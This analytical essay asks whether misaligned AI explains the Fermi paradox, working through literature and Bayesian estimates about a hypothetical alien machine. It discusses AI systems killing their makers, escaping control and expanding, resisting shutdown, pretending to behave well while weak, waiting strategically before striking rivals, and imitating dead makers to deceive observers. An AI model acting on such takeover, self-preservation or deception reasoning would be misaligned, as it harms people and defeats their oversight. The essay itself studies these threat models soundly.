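Bostrom expects that a Great Filter ahead of us would be a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster. Misaligned AI could be that technology. But it would explain the silent sky only if AI commonly ends the civilization that made it (the *ending claim*) and commonly leaves nothing that distant astronomers could see (the *silence claim*). Either claim could be true without the other. An AI could kill everyone on its home planet and then surround a thousand stars with solar collectors, or it could look after its makers for a million years on one planet with no signs visible from afar.

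### AI before spaceflight

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that civilizations develop dangerous AI long before they settle other planets. AI can improve quickly because it depends mainly on data and computing power. Spaceflight is held back by limits on energy and materials and by a harsh environment, and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. Until a civilization has such a settlement, one disaster can reach everyone. Garrett thinks a species living on several planets would be safer, because people on one could survive a disaster on another and learn from it. The species could also test risky AI at a remote outpost.

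He describes two dangers. Rival groups are likely to put AI into weapons and military decisions before it is superintelligent, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. A civilization that survives this may then build a superintelligence that doesn't need its makers and sees little point in using energy and space to support them. It could kill them with an engineered virus, for example.

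Garrett concludes that a civilization typically communicates by radio for only about 100 to 200 years. (Humanity has had radio for about 130.) He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy using radio at a given time. R* is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of planets per system suitable for life. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and advanced technology. Garrett puts the product of the first three factors at about 0.1 per year and the product of the next three at 0.1, a value he calls optimistic. N is then about 0.01 × L, or one to two civilizations. Radio telescopes that see only a small patch of sky at a time would probably miss them.

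This explains the lack of radio signals well, but not the lack of expansion. At Garrett's values, a new technical civilization appears every century. If that rate had held for five billion years, there would have been 50 million of them, and settlements or machines can last long after the radio stops. Unless the chance of leaving an expanding successor is below about one in 50 million, we should expect at least one. Garrett also mentions that many biologists prefer far lower values for the middle factors. If their product were 10^-7 instead of 0.1, a civilization would appear only once every 100 million years. There would then usually be none to hear even if each one lasted a million years, which would leave very little of the silence for AI to explain.

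Another planet might also be a poor refuge from a superintelligence, because software can travel from Earth to Mars by radio in under half an hour. Commercial plans suggest that AI hardware could even leave Earth in bulk before people do, though these plans may come to nothing. Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX presented a satellite designed as an orbital data centre, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them.

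### A second intelligent species

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, proposes AI by process of elimination. A 2019 study put the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, natural disasters would end only about 0.2% of civilizations within 200 years. Climate change is slow enough for people to respond to it. Nuclear weapons require rare expertise, and humanity has so far survived them. Bailey thinks the filter has to act too fast for a species to adapt, and that AI is a better candidate because it is spreading quickly and nobody fully understands it. However, an argument by elimination has to cover the plausible alternatives, and Bailey doesn't consider engineered diseases, for instance.

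Bailey compares AI to a second intelligent species to show how it might end its makers. When modern humans met the Neanderthals, they interbred with them, killed them and possibly ate them. A planet may have room for only one most intelligent species. Bailey uses the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence to answer the objection that AI might be friendly or have no urge to expand. He takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are completely independent, which is closer to the no-correlation claim than to Bostrom's.

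The comparison supports the ending claim but counts against the silence claim. The humans who replaced the Neanderthals went on to settle every continent except Antarctica and lit up much of the planet at night. If AI replaces its makers similarly, distant astronomers should have more to see afterwards. Bailey suggests at one point that the filter might be a competitive AI that moves through space and eliminates any biological rivals that reveal themselves. Finding a machine that had spared Earth for a million years would be only weak evidence against this, because humans have revealed themselves by radio for only about a century.

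### Why an AI that kills its makers should be visible

Garrett himself points out that a machine civilization would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. This leads to the standard objection. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) develops it from Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". ("Unfriendly" is an older term for AI whose goals are bad for people.) If AI had destroyed one civilization after another, we should see those AIs spreading, or they should already have reached Earth and left no one alive to observe them.

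Katja Grace had made the argument earlier in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. When a civilization's AI takes over everything within reach, the civilization's star has passed the entire Great Filter, even if the AI's makers are dead. It is therefore hard to believe both that most of the filter lies ahead of us and that expanding AI is the main danger. If one technological civilization in ten produced such an AI, the chance that none of fifty civilizations would produce one, leaving the sky empty, is only about 0.5%. Anyone who thinks the danger is that high should conclude that very few civilizations have reached our stage, and that most of the filter is therefore behind us.

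Grace adds an argument from the self-indication assumption (SIA), a disputed rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation. If civilizations at our stage usually produce an expanding AI, our region can contain only about one of them, because the first would have taken the rest of the space. If they usually don't, there may be a million, and SIA multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by a million. Many people distrust a rule that can produce so much confidence without any new observation. An alien machine would be more ordinary evidence for the same hypothesis, because it would show that at least one other civilization had got this far without its AI taking everything.

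Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that the objection has an odd consequence. If at most one of the two dangers can be real, convincing evidence for both might be more reassuring than convincing evidence for one. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be reliable, warning of a danger if and only if it is real, or unreliable, deciding each warning by a coin toss. Suppose also that we give a 10% chance to a filter ahead, 10% to unfriendly AI and 80% to neither. If she warns only about AI, the chance that one of the dangers is real rises from 20% to about 43%. If she warns about both, we know that she is unreliable, and the chance stays at 20%.

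All of this assumes that an AI that kills its makers then expands. If such an AI could stay quiet instead, unfriendly AI could itself be the filter, and Miller's reason for reassurance would no longer hold.

### War, self-destruction and modest goals

The objection doesn't apply to Garrett's first danger, because a war fought with AI weapons could destroy a civilization before any machine could carry on alone. But if the weapons did what their commanders wanted, the war would be a failure of politics more than of alignment. To be the Great Filter, such wars would also have to prevent recovery and happen in nearly every civilization, even though civilizations may develop their technologies in different orders. If 99.9% of Garrett's 50 million civilizations ended this way, 50,000 would still survive.

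Perhaps the AI destroys itself as well. A commenter on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* suggests that an unstable AI might become less stable each time it modifies itself, making it more likely to destroy itself as it grows more powerful. Any probe clever enough to colonize other stars would risk the same breakdown. The reply in that discussion was that an explanation has to cover every case, and that 100,000 AIs are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Even a 50% chance that all 100,000 failed would require each to have at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of remaining stable. A machine that had worked for a million years would be a stable AI, which this explanation requires to be almost impossible.

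An AI could also fail soon after killing its makers if it still relied on them for electricity and spare parts. Ivliev's proposal allows for this, since it places the filter before a civilization's AI can run industry away from its home planet. However, the AI would have to be capable enough to kill everyone yet overlook its dependence on them. An AI able to plan would presumably wait until it could maintain itself.

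The third possibility is that the AI doesn't want to expand. A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the forum version of Lewis's essay, gives the example of *wireheading*, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal and keeps it at the maximum. Such a machine might kill its makers because they could switch it off, and then have little use for a second star. (It might still want a great deal of energy and shielding to protect the signal, so even this goal doesn't guarantee modesty.)

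If machines are modest, the death of the makers explains surprisingly little of the silence. Let m be the share of civilizations that AI ends, u the chance that an AI without makers expands visibly, and w the chance that a civilization whose makers survive does. The overall chance of visible expansion is

m × u + (1 − m) × w.

With a million technological civilizations, the silent sky limits the share that expand visibly to about one in a million. If AI ends 99% of civilizations, the chance that surviving makers expand (w) can be as high as one in 10,000, because so few are left. But the chance that machines expand after killing their makers (u) still has to be below about one in a million. The makers' deaths explain why they don't expand, but something else has to explain why almost none of the machines do. Whatever stops those machines might also restrain machines that serve living makers.

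*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) reverses this reasoning and uses the silence as evidence about AI. If AI based on explicit rules could come to treat the whole Milky Way as a resource, we should see the results, so their absence counts against that approach to AI. Neural networks, by contrast, are consistent with what we observe. The inference assumes that old alien societies have built advanced AI, which finding an alien machine would make much more plausible. But it also requires some idea of which methods those societies used. If nobody has seen an expanding AI of any kind, the silence counts against expansion in general and doesn't show whether neural networks are safer than explicit rules.

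Expanding AI might also move too close to the speed of light for us to see it coming. One commenter on the forum version of Lewis's essay believed that AI reliably leads to this kind of expansion, but admitted that observing another isolated civilization would more or less refute the belief. An old, quiet machine would also more or less refute it, since its makers' AI would have had plenty of time to expand across the Galaxy and didn't. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* accepts that unfriendly AI can't be the filter in the normal sense, but suggests a possible exception if AI can travel faster than light. Such an AI could overrun the universe so quickly that any observers would have to be among the first to arise. The post calls the idea very speculative, and finding a machine far older than humanity would count heavily against it.

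### Traces of failed attempts

Other civilizations may have seen the danger and tried to build AI that would protect them. Miller and Felton (2017) argue in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management* that older civilizations have probably tried any way of avoiding disaster that looks promising and takes few resources. Because we see none of these civilizations, we should be less confident that such strategies work.

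They treat friendly AI somewhat differently, in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020). A friendly AI that got out of control might leave a trace, whereas a failed peace treaty would not. Since we see no such traces, it is unlikely that many civilizations have tried to build friendly AI and failed. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 had tried, that 90% had failed, and that one failure in a hundred had left a trace we would have noticed. We should then expect about nine traces, and the chance of seeing none would be only about one in 8,000.

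The lack of visible failures is less encouraging than it sounds, because successful attempts ought to leave traces too, perhaps larger ones. The silence mainly suggests that few civilizations have tried. Miller and Felton suggest that others may have held back because they found good evidence that friendly AI was too difficult or too dangerous. There may also never have been many civilizations, or something else may have ended them first. An alien machine could change the argument, because it might be one of the missing traces. If researchers learned that it had killed the makers it was designed to protect, they would know of at least one failure that astronomers had missed, and would have to ask how many more there were.

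### What the makers' fate would show

Bailey writes that discovering an alien AI with no sign of earlier biological intelligence "would certainly move the needle" towards AI as a cause of the filter. How strongly the discovery would support that explanation depends on what else could have happened to the AI's makers.

The makers' absence is easy to explain without supposing that their machines killed them. Natural extinction is improbable within 200 years, but it is more likely over a machine's much longer lifetime. If the yearly risk were a tenth of the lower limit that Bailey cites, the chance of extinction within a million years would be about 68%. The makers might also have died in a war or an epidemic that had nothing to do with AI. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, notes that technology can spread far from the biosphere that produced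 it and outlast it. Species whose stars grow old will eventually have to leave. Long-lived cultures may also gradually turn themselves into machines, in which case the machines that researchers were examining would be the makers themselves.

Two rival estimates illustrate the effect. In the first, AI ends 90% of the civilizations that build it, and in the second, 10%. Let x be the chance that makers who survive their AI are gone for some other reason by the time we discover the machine. The chance of finding a machine without its makers is then 0.9 + 0.1x under the first estimate and 0.1 + 0.9x under the second. The table gives the likelihood ratio for three values of x.

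| What people find | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine with living makers | 9 to 1 for the 10% estimate | 9 to 1 for the 10% estimate | 9 to 1 for the 10% estimate |
| One machine that outlived its makers | 9 to 1 for the 90% estimate | 1.7 to 1 for the 90% estimate | 1.09 to 1 for the 90% estimate |
| Ten unrelated machines that all outlived their makers | 3.5 billion to 1 for the 90% estimate | about 240 to 1 for the 90% estimate | 2.3 to 1 for the 90% estimate |

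**Living makers** would be strong evidence against the ending claim however dangerous the universe is in other ways, because those dangers affect both estimates equally. If the makers could still correct their machine after a million years, that would also challenge Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, though he could reply that a million years of good behaviour isn't a guarantee. The find would slightly strengthen the silence claim, since the AI and its makers would both have stayed quiet. De Visscher suggests that an AI's task might be to maximize its makers' chance of survival. An AI that did this without visible engineering would leave the sky silent with its makers still alive, and the silence would then need an explanation unrelated to misalignment.

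**A machine that outlived its makers** would be weak evidence for the ending claim if it were very old, because x would be high. Knowing when the makers vanished would help far more than knowing only that they had. If researchers could show that it happened within a century of the makers' AI transition, the ratio would return to nearly 9 to 1, since an unrelated extinction would be unlikely to fall in that one century out of ten thousand. Even then, x would not be quite zero, because a civilization that can build advanced AI can probably build other dangerous things. Researchers would also have to allow for a selection effect. Living makers may recall or replace their old machines, in which case the ones left for others to find will tend to be those whose makers are gone.

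Such a machine would matter for the silence claim whatever had killed its makers. Hanson's remark that an unfriendly AI "should be visible" is an expectation about what AI does when nobody controls it, and this machine would be an uncontrolled AI that had stayed small. It would prove that an uncontrolled AI can stay small, but not that almost all of them do. If there have been a million such machines, explaining the silent sky would require roughly 999,999 in a million to stay small.

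**A dead relic** may be easier to find than the working machine supposed here. It might be what remains of an AI that destroyed itself, or of a civilization that fought Garrett's war. It might equally have worn out after working for ten million years. Its makers might not have reached their AI transition when they launched it. Humanity launched Voyager 1 in 1977, and anyone who found it in a million years could not tell from it whether AI had killed us. A relic would therefore hardly affect the ending claim unless researchers could tell what it was for and what had happened to its makers. It would support the silence claim a little if it had clearly been an advanced AI that failed soon after its makers switched it on.

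**Machines of several origins** would give the silence claim its strongest support. If half of all AI transitions led to visible expansion, ten known transitions would all be quiet only about one time in a thousand. Observer selection weakens this evidence too, but ten known transitions would also imply that AI transitions are fairly common, which makes the emptiness of the rest of the sky harder to attribute to luck. They could support the ending claim much less. As the table shows, even ten sets of missing makers would favour the 90% estimate by only 2.3 to 1 if most species disappear eventually anyway.

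A mixture would be more informative. Suppose five of the ten machines had living makers, the other five had killed theirs, and all ten were equally quiet. The ending claim would then be about half true, and misaligned AI would be a serious danger to any civilization that built it. But it could hardly explain the silent sky, because the civilizations that avoided it would be as silent as the ones it killed.

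## Whether restraint would reveal an alien machine's goals

If the makers are gone, researchers can't ask them what they wanted and would have to infer the machine's goals from its behaviour. Most strikingly, it has left Earth alone for a million years. But the three people who took nothing from the unattended shop had different reasons, and a machine that could take a planet apart may have more possible reasons for restraint than they did.

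The table lists seven. For each it gives an aligned machine and a misaligned one that would both leave Earth alone.

| Why it leaves Earth alone | An aligned machine that fits | A misaligned machine that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Its makers valued all life, and so does it | It killed its makers to protect the other life on their planet |
| Easily satisfied goals | Its makers wanted one archive, which it finished long ago | Its makers wanted an explorer, but it only counts one moon's craters |
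| Limits set by its makers | It follows their rule against touching inhabited planets | It would take Earth if it could get round a block on copying itself |
| Fear of stronger powers | It hides to protect its makers | It hides from anyone who might punish it for killing them |
| Waiting for a colder universe | It is saving energy for its makers' descendants | It is saving energy for a purpose they would have hated |
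| Learning from Earth | It sends its findings home | It is preparing for wars its makers never wanted |
| Failure or decay | It still looks after its makers but can't start new projects | A fault erased its instructions along with its ambitions |

Only concern for others would be a final goal that people on Earth could rely on.

Easily satisfied goals could explain a lot of restraint. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that civilizations which stay at home might be common, because a civilization that wants only a limited amount of something can eventually get it from local resources. A civilization may also stop expanding without wanting to stop. In a simulation in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), one civilization dominated the galaxy but left a small neighbour alive. Each of the dominant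 civilization's planets had used up its colonization attempts, had no other planets within reach, or could reach only unsuitable ones where colonies kept dying out. The paper takes this as support for the *zoo hypothesis*, on which advanced civilizations leave younger ones undisturbed, but the simulated civilization stopped because it could no longer expand.

*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) calls the zoo hypothesis the most plausible way to reconcile many past civilizations with our lack of evidence for them, but objects that several civilizations would have no reason to keep the same rules for the zoo. A single machine avoids this objection because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. However, the hypothesis doesn't specify the zookeeper's motive. People set up nature reserves because they love animals, want to study them, or are required to by law.

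If a machine held back because of limits its makers set, its restraint would reveal more about the makers than about the machine. Sandberg and colleagues point out that decisions made before a launch could bind distant colonies even after contact ends, especially if something enforces those decisions. A machine built so that it can't copy itself might want the whole Solar System but never take it. Observers who didn't know about the block would think the machine was holding back by choice.

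A machine with almost any goal could hold back out of fear. *Where to Search For Life* (2026), a playful paper about science fiction, summarizes the Dark Forest hypothesis, which holds that a species does best to avoid contact at all costs if there is any chance that a hostile and advanced species exists in the Galaxy. Dismantling a planet would be hard to hide, so a frightened machine would leave planets whole. But it would also have a reason to silence a neighbour whose signals might attract attention. The machine has tolerated about a century of human radio, which is weak evidence that it isn't frightened.

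The supposition rules out a dead machine but not a partly broken one. A well-designed machine needn't decay, though. Sandberg and colleagues note that a system can have some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding backups, even very slowly. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of being lost in any century, and the surviving copies replace the lost ones. A machine that starts with two copies, has 20 after 100,000 years and 27 after a million, and keeps adding them at this slowing rate has about a 50% chance of never losing them all.

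### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the same energy can erase more bits in a colder place. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K, or three degrees above absolute zero. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will cool to about 2.7 × 10^-30 K in 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase roughly 10^30 times as many bits. Earth's mass could then power more computing than burning the whole observable universe could today. They call waiting for this cooling *aestivation*, after the sleep of some animals through a hot summer.

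They argue that nearly any goal benefits from more computing, whether a civilization wants knowledge or as many happy minds as possible. To explain the silent sky, they also have to assume that early civilizations spread widely, settled their internal disagreements and can defend what they hold. Explaining a single quiet machine only requires that its goal can wait and that nobody takes its resources in the meantime. It wouldn't need to put out the Sun to save fuel, because a star like the Sun gives off less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its lifetime.

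People would be safe from such a machine for longer than the Sun will shine, but it would be sparing Earth only because it planned to use it later.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is currently nothing to gain by waiting. A computer has to get rid of the disorder its errors produce. The aestivation argument assumes that this disorder must go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder. But today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. A machine could run an engine between a hot rock and a cold one, use the power to clear its memory, and push the disorder into the cold rock. The number of bits it can clear this way depends on how far the rocks are from equilibrium, and waiting does not increase it.

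By their reasoning, waiting is worthwhile only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. They even think the cooling of the universe is a reason to take control of matter, because a machine could use inert material to trap some of today's warmer radiation and use it later. If they are right, a machine that wanted as much computing as possible would have been active in the Solar System long ago, so its inactivity needs another explanation. They warn that their model leaves out features of the expanding universe that could undermine both sides' arguments.

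A sleeping civilization might still have a machine near Earth, since, as Ivliev points out, computing at home doesn't rule out sending cheap probes.

### Learning from Earth

Vinding considers gathering information the most plausible single motive for visiting Earth, though not necessarily more likely than all the others combined. Civilizations are probably rare, so each one is a valuable example. An expanding civilization may also expect to meet others as powerful as itself. Any simulations of them would be more accurate if they drew on real histories, including those of species that might have built a civilization under slightly different conditions. When Hanson polled 1,243 people on Twitter about the most likely main motive for alien visits, more than 65% chose studying life on Earth.

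An observer that wants to know how a civilization develops naturally should interfere with it as little as it can. Vinding gives about a 75% chance that visitors with this motive would not be clearly visible. The motive would also explain why the machine did nothing about smallpox, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it cares about people.

Curiosity of this kind is compatible with a very wide range of final goals. For example, a machine whose final goal is to count the craters on a moon would have reason to find out whether anyone is likely to try to take that moon.

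A machine's curiosity could even look like kindness. Vinding suggests that curious visitors might occasionally step in to prevent humanity from destroying itself, because they would learn more about future expanders from a civilization that survived. If the machine disabled a nuclear missile in flight, people wouldn't know whether it cared about them or only wanted to keep studying them.

### How much restraint would count for

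With so many rival explanations, restraint would be fairly likely even if advanced minds didn't share benevolent values. Suppose its probability would then be 60%. Machines that happened to care about others anyway might account for 10 percentage points, easily satisfied goals and curiosity for 15 each, and limits set by the machines' makers, fear, waiting and partial failure for 5 each. These are guesses, but Vinding's estimate of about 40% for the chance that aliens near Earth would not be clearly visible gives some support for a total of about this size. The chance of restraint should be higher than 40%, because a machine in plain view might also take nothing.

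If the probability of restraint is 90% with shared benevolent values and 60% without them, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and observing restraint would raise the probability of such values from 10% to about 14%.

People on Earth might care more about whether this particular machine wishes them well. With the same figures, the chance that it is restrained and cares about others is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the overall chance that it is restrained is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63. After a million years of restraint, the chance that concern for others was the reason would therefore be only about 29%.

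Ruling out one rival explanation would hardly help. If Bennett and colleagues are right that the machines that would have waited are computing instead, the 60% falls to 55% and the belief in shared values rises only to about 15%. If researchers could somehow establish that the machine's motive was concern for others, the ratio would be 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the belief would rise to 50%.

### Histories that leave nobody to ask

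Even a ratio of 1.5 may be too high because of observer selection. Only people on a spared planet can ask whether it was spared, so Earth's escape might seem to be no evidence at all.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, explains the mistake in a similar argument about the Cold War. Our survival is evidence that the Cold War was safe, because safe conflicts leave survivors more often than dangerous ones. This is true even though anyone discussing the Cold War today must have survived it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also argues against the claim that catastrophes we could never have observed bias what we learn from the historical record.

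One of Armstrong's readers gives the example of a game show in which six contestants face a challenge that three survive, and another six face a harder one that two survive. A survivor who doesn't know which challenge she faced should give odds of 3 to 2 that it was the easier one, even though only survivors can be asked.

That is the same ratio of 1.5, but the contestants existed before their challenge, just as people existed before the Cold War, whereas no human would ever have existed if a machine had consumed Earth in the age of the dinosaurs. When the observers might never have existed, the two main rules of anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact that we exist) can disagree.

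Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, past, present and future. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Grace relied on to argue that AI is not a big threat, we should reason as if we were picked from all possible observers. As an example, suppose a universe has a thousand planets like Earth, each with a machine nearby. If advanced minds share benevolent values, the machines spare 900 of the planets; otherwise they spare 600. Every spared planet produces the same number of people.

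Under SIA, the extra people count in favour of shared values. The ratio is 900 to 600, which raises the 10% belief to 14%. Under SSA, if only people on such planets count as observers, all of them live on a spared planet whichever hypothesis is true, so the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 10%.

SSA can give other answers, depending on who counts as an observer. If we include the machines' makers, and each machine had as many makers as there are people on each spared planet, then people on spared planets are 900 of every 1,900 observers under shared values and 600 of every 1,600 otherwise. The ratio is about 1.26, which raises the belief to about 12%. If the universe contains only one planet like Earth, SSA gives 14%, as SIA does, because people are then more likely to exist at all if the machine is benevolent.

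Researchers haven't settled on one rule. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies SSA, SIA and an approach based on decision theory to expanding civilizations. It notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA, while others have used SIA. Armstrong has since marked the later part of his post obsolete because he thinks such questions can't be answered without decision theory.

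In the worst case, the machine's sparing of Earth before humans existed is no evidence of its goals. But observer selection applies only to actions that would have kept us from existing. The machine could have mined the asteroid belt or taken Mercury apart without preventing humans from evolving, and astronomers would have noticed. Untouched asteroids would therefore be evidence that the machine doesn't want all the matter it can get. They would be weaker evidence of benevolence, because curiosity or an easily satisfied goal could also explain them.

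### The next fifty years

Our existence today doesn't guarantee that the machine will leave Earth alone from now on. If people write down their predictions now and check them in fifty years, the predictions could in principle turn out to be right or wrong.

Another fifty quiet years might still add very little evidence. A machine with a fixed one-in-a-million chance per year of attacking Earth has a 99.995% chance of staying quiet for fifty years, so those years would barely distinguish it from a machine that would never attack. Neither SSA nor SIA supports discarding the whole past record because of observer selection, since many generations of people lived before us and were observers too. Someone who discarded it anyway couldn't rule out a far more dangerous machine, such as one with a 1% chance of attacking per year. That machine would have only about a 61% chance of staying quiet for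 fifty years, so another fifty quiet years would favour the harmless machine over it by about 1.65 to 1.

The coming decades would matter much more if the machine's behaviour depended on what humans could do. Vinding's *From AI to distant probes* describes this possibility with the roles reversed, in a future where probes from Earth quietly study younger civilizations around other stars. The probes take a special interest in civilizations close to matching their technology, and step in before these catch up, to keep their own influence over the future. Vinding puts the chance of such a future at perhaps 1 to 10%. Alien probes could just as well be studying Earth in this way.

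Let v be the value to a machine of another year of observations, h the chance that humans become too powerful to control during that year, and L what the machine would lose if they did. It should go on waiting as long as

v > h × L.

If L is a million times v, the machine should wait while h is below one in a million. For nearly all of the last million years, nothing on Earth came near that limit. Humans might now pass it within decades, perhaps during their own AI transition. A machine following this rule would therefore have stayed quiet for a million years, even if it might act soon.

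The usual worry about a misaligned AI on Earth is that it might behave well while it is too weak to take control. The alien machine is presumably already strong enough, so it has had little reason to pretend. A machine whose overriding goal was to prevent rivals would also have had little reason to wait, and Vinding thinks it would have dealt with life on Earth long ago. Waiting makes more sense for a machine that also values information, or that finds small civilizations too harmless to act against.

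An aestivating civilization would have a similar reason to leave guards. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave behind machines that prevent younger civilizations from using up its resources, for instance by stopping them from launching self-copying probes. Hanson's government that bans expansion would do the same for a different reason. Sandberg and colleagues add that whoever keeps a zoo must eventually either limit the young civilization's technology or bring it into its own system. On that view, perfect non-interference can't last if the young civilization keeps advancing.

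Watching the machine as humans approached its level would therefore be much more informative than watching it for another uneventful century. Suppose a benevolent machine has an 80% chance of letting humans catch up (it might step in to protect someone else), and a machine that waits only until a rival appears has a 5% chance. If people had thought the two equally likely, seeing the machine let humans catch up would raise their confidence that it was benevolent to about 94%.

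People wouldn't know how far humans could go before the machine acted. It might act when humans built their first self-copying factory, when they launched a probe to another star, or when they had settled a thousand planetary systems. If it let the first probe go, that would be evidence that its limit wasn't that low, but people still wouldn't know whether it had a higher one.

An intervention would also be hard to interpret. If the machine destroyed a self-copying probe and harmed nobody, it might be protecting its own future supplies or life on the planets the probe would have reached. An attack that killed everyone on Earth would be clearer evidence of its goals, but nobody here would survive to use that evidence.

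If a machine let humans become able to destroy it, that would be the strongest evidence that its restraint was not strategic. Instrumental convergence makes such behavior surprising for most goals. Concern for others could explain it, as could a rule built in by the machine's makers or a fault in the system meant to warn it about rivals.

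## Which observations would be informative and which would not

A million years of restraint would be fairly weak evidence about an alien machine's values, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5. Other observations of the machine might be much more informative, and some exciting ones would be even less so. The table gives verdicts on twelve possible observations. Strong evidence means a likelihood ratio of at least about 5, if the observation is genuine. In the last column, the ending claim is about the makers' deaths and the silence claim is about the lack of visible traces.

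| Observation | Orthogonality | Value convergence | Misaligned AI as the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living makers who still direct the machine | Very little | Very little | Strong evidence against the ending claim |
| Unrelated machines with similar final goals | Some evidence against the no-correlation claim | Strong evidence for | Some support for the silence claim |
| Unrelated machines with different final goals | Strong evidence for | Evidence against, strong for bold versions | Some support for the silence claim |
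| Records of many other civilizations | Strong either way, if they cover goals | Strong either way, if they cover goals | Strong either way, and better than any other row |
| Conduct where taking would be cheap and unpunished | Very little | Moderate either way | Very little |
| A mind open to inspection | Could confirm the possibility claim | Moderate either way | Some, if it remembers its makers |
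| Speed | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Materials | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Age alone | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Elusiveness | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Silence | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Friendly messages | Very little | Very little | Very little |

### Speed, materials, age, elusiveness and silence

The machine's speed would be evidence about its engines, but would reveal little about its goals. A machine that protects weaker life and one that only counts craters would both have reason to reach distant places quickly, so speed is about equally probable whatever the machine's goals are. Its materials would not reveal its goals either. An alloy with a mix of isotopes unlike the Solar System's would help to prove that the machine was alien, and different mixes in two machines might show that they came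 from different stars.

In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, Avi Loeb argues that something like natural selection operates on alien technology. Machines that last, travel fast, multiply and repair themselves spread the furthest, so people are most likely to meet those first and should expect impressive hardware in any case. If only one alien machine in a thousand can last a million years, every machine that people find still working after that time will be one of those, and its durability will show only that it was among the machines people could have found.

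Loeb thinks the same selection applies to conduct. Asked on a podcast whether aliens would follow Kant's rational morality, he said he doubted that all the intelligent beings in the Milky Way would commit to any morality. He expects us to meet whichever code of conduct spreads best. A machine that had taken almost nothing would fit his argument slightly poorly, since the argument favours machines that multiply.

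A machine's great age would not by itself show whether it was aligned with its makers, since a machine that served its makers faithfully and one that killed them could both be a million years old.

Aliens' elusiveness would be weak evidence about alignment because it has too many possible explanations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could a single alien message destroy us* suggests that aliens watching us here would be an existence proof that alignment is possible, but a misaligned machine could watch us too. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, considers tiny alien robots that lie dormant on Earth until people unwittingly cross some threshold. Until then, they would be as hard to spot as a harmless observer.

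Silence is no easier to interpret. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) presents a small game in which Earth chooses whether to broadcast. If it does, nearby aliens can reply, ignore it or strike. A strike is worth −1 to Earth and some positive amount to the aliens, because it removes a possible future enemy. Every other outcome is worth 0 to both. Earth can only lose by broadcasting, so it should stay silent. This conclusion depends heavily on valuing a friendly reply at 0. If a reply were worth 1 to Earth, broadcasting would make sense whenever Earth thought a reply more likely than a strike.

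Silence could also be meant to protect others. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (James Miller and Turchin, 2025) describes a "reverse dark forest", in which civilizations keep quiet so that misaligned AIs can't tell who else is out there. This uncertainty is supposed to discourage those AIs from expanding recklessly. So a machine might be silent out of fear, out of concern for everyone's safety, or because it has nothing to say to us.

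### Makers who appear to be alive

Finding a machine whose makers were still alive and able to correct it would show that at least one civilization had survived its AI transition and remained in control. It would be much weaker evidence about how intelligence relates to values, because a machine that obeys orders may only reflect what its makers want.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment usually succeeds and that it usually fails. Suppose also that people who find an old machine have an 80% chance of finding its makers alive if alignment usually succeeds (not 100%, because some makers will have died out for other reasons), and a 10% chance if it usually fails. Finding living makers would then multiply the odds that alignment usually succeeds by 8, raising the probability from 50% to 89%.

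From a distance, though, people would see only *apparent* makers, perhaps voices giving instructions that the machine seems to follow. A machine that had killed its makers might imitate them. Suppose that where alignment usually fails, machines without makers would do this half the time. The chance of seeing apparent makers there is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Where alignment usually succeeds, most machines without makers lost them through no fault of their own and have nothing to hide, so the 80% can stay as it is. The belief now rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.55), or 59%. (If those machines also imitated their makers half the time, the 80% would become 90% and the answer would be 62%.)

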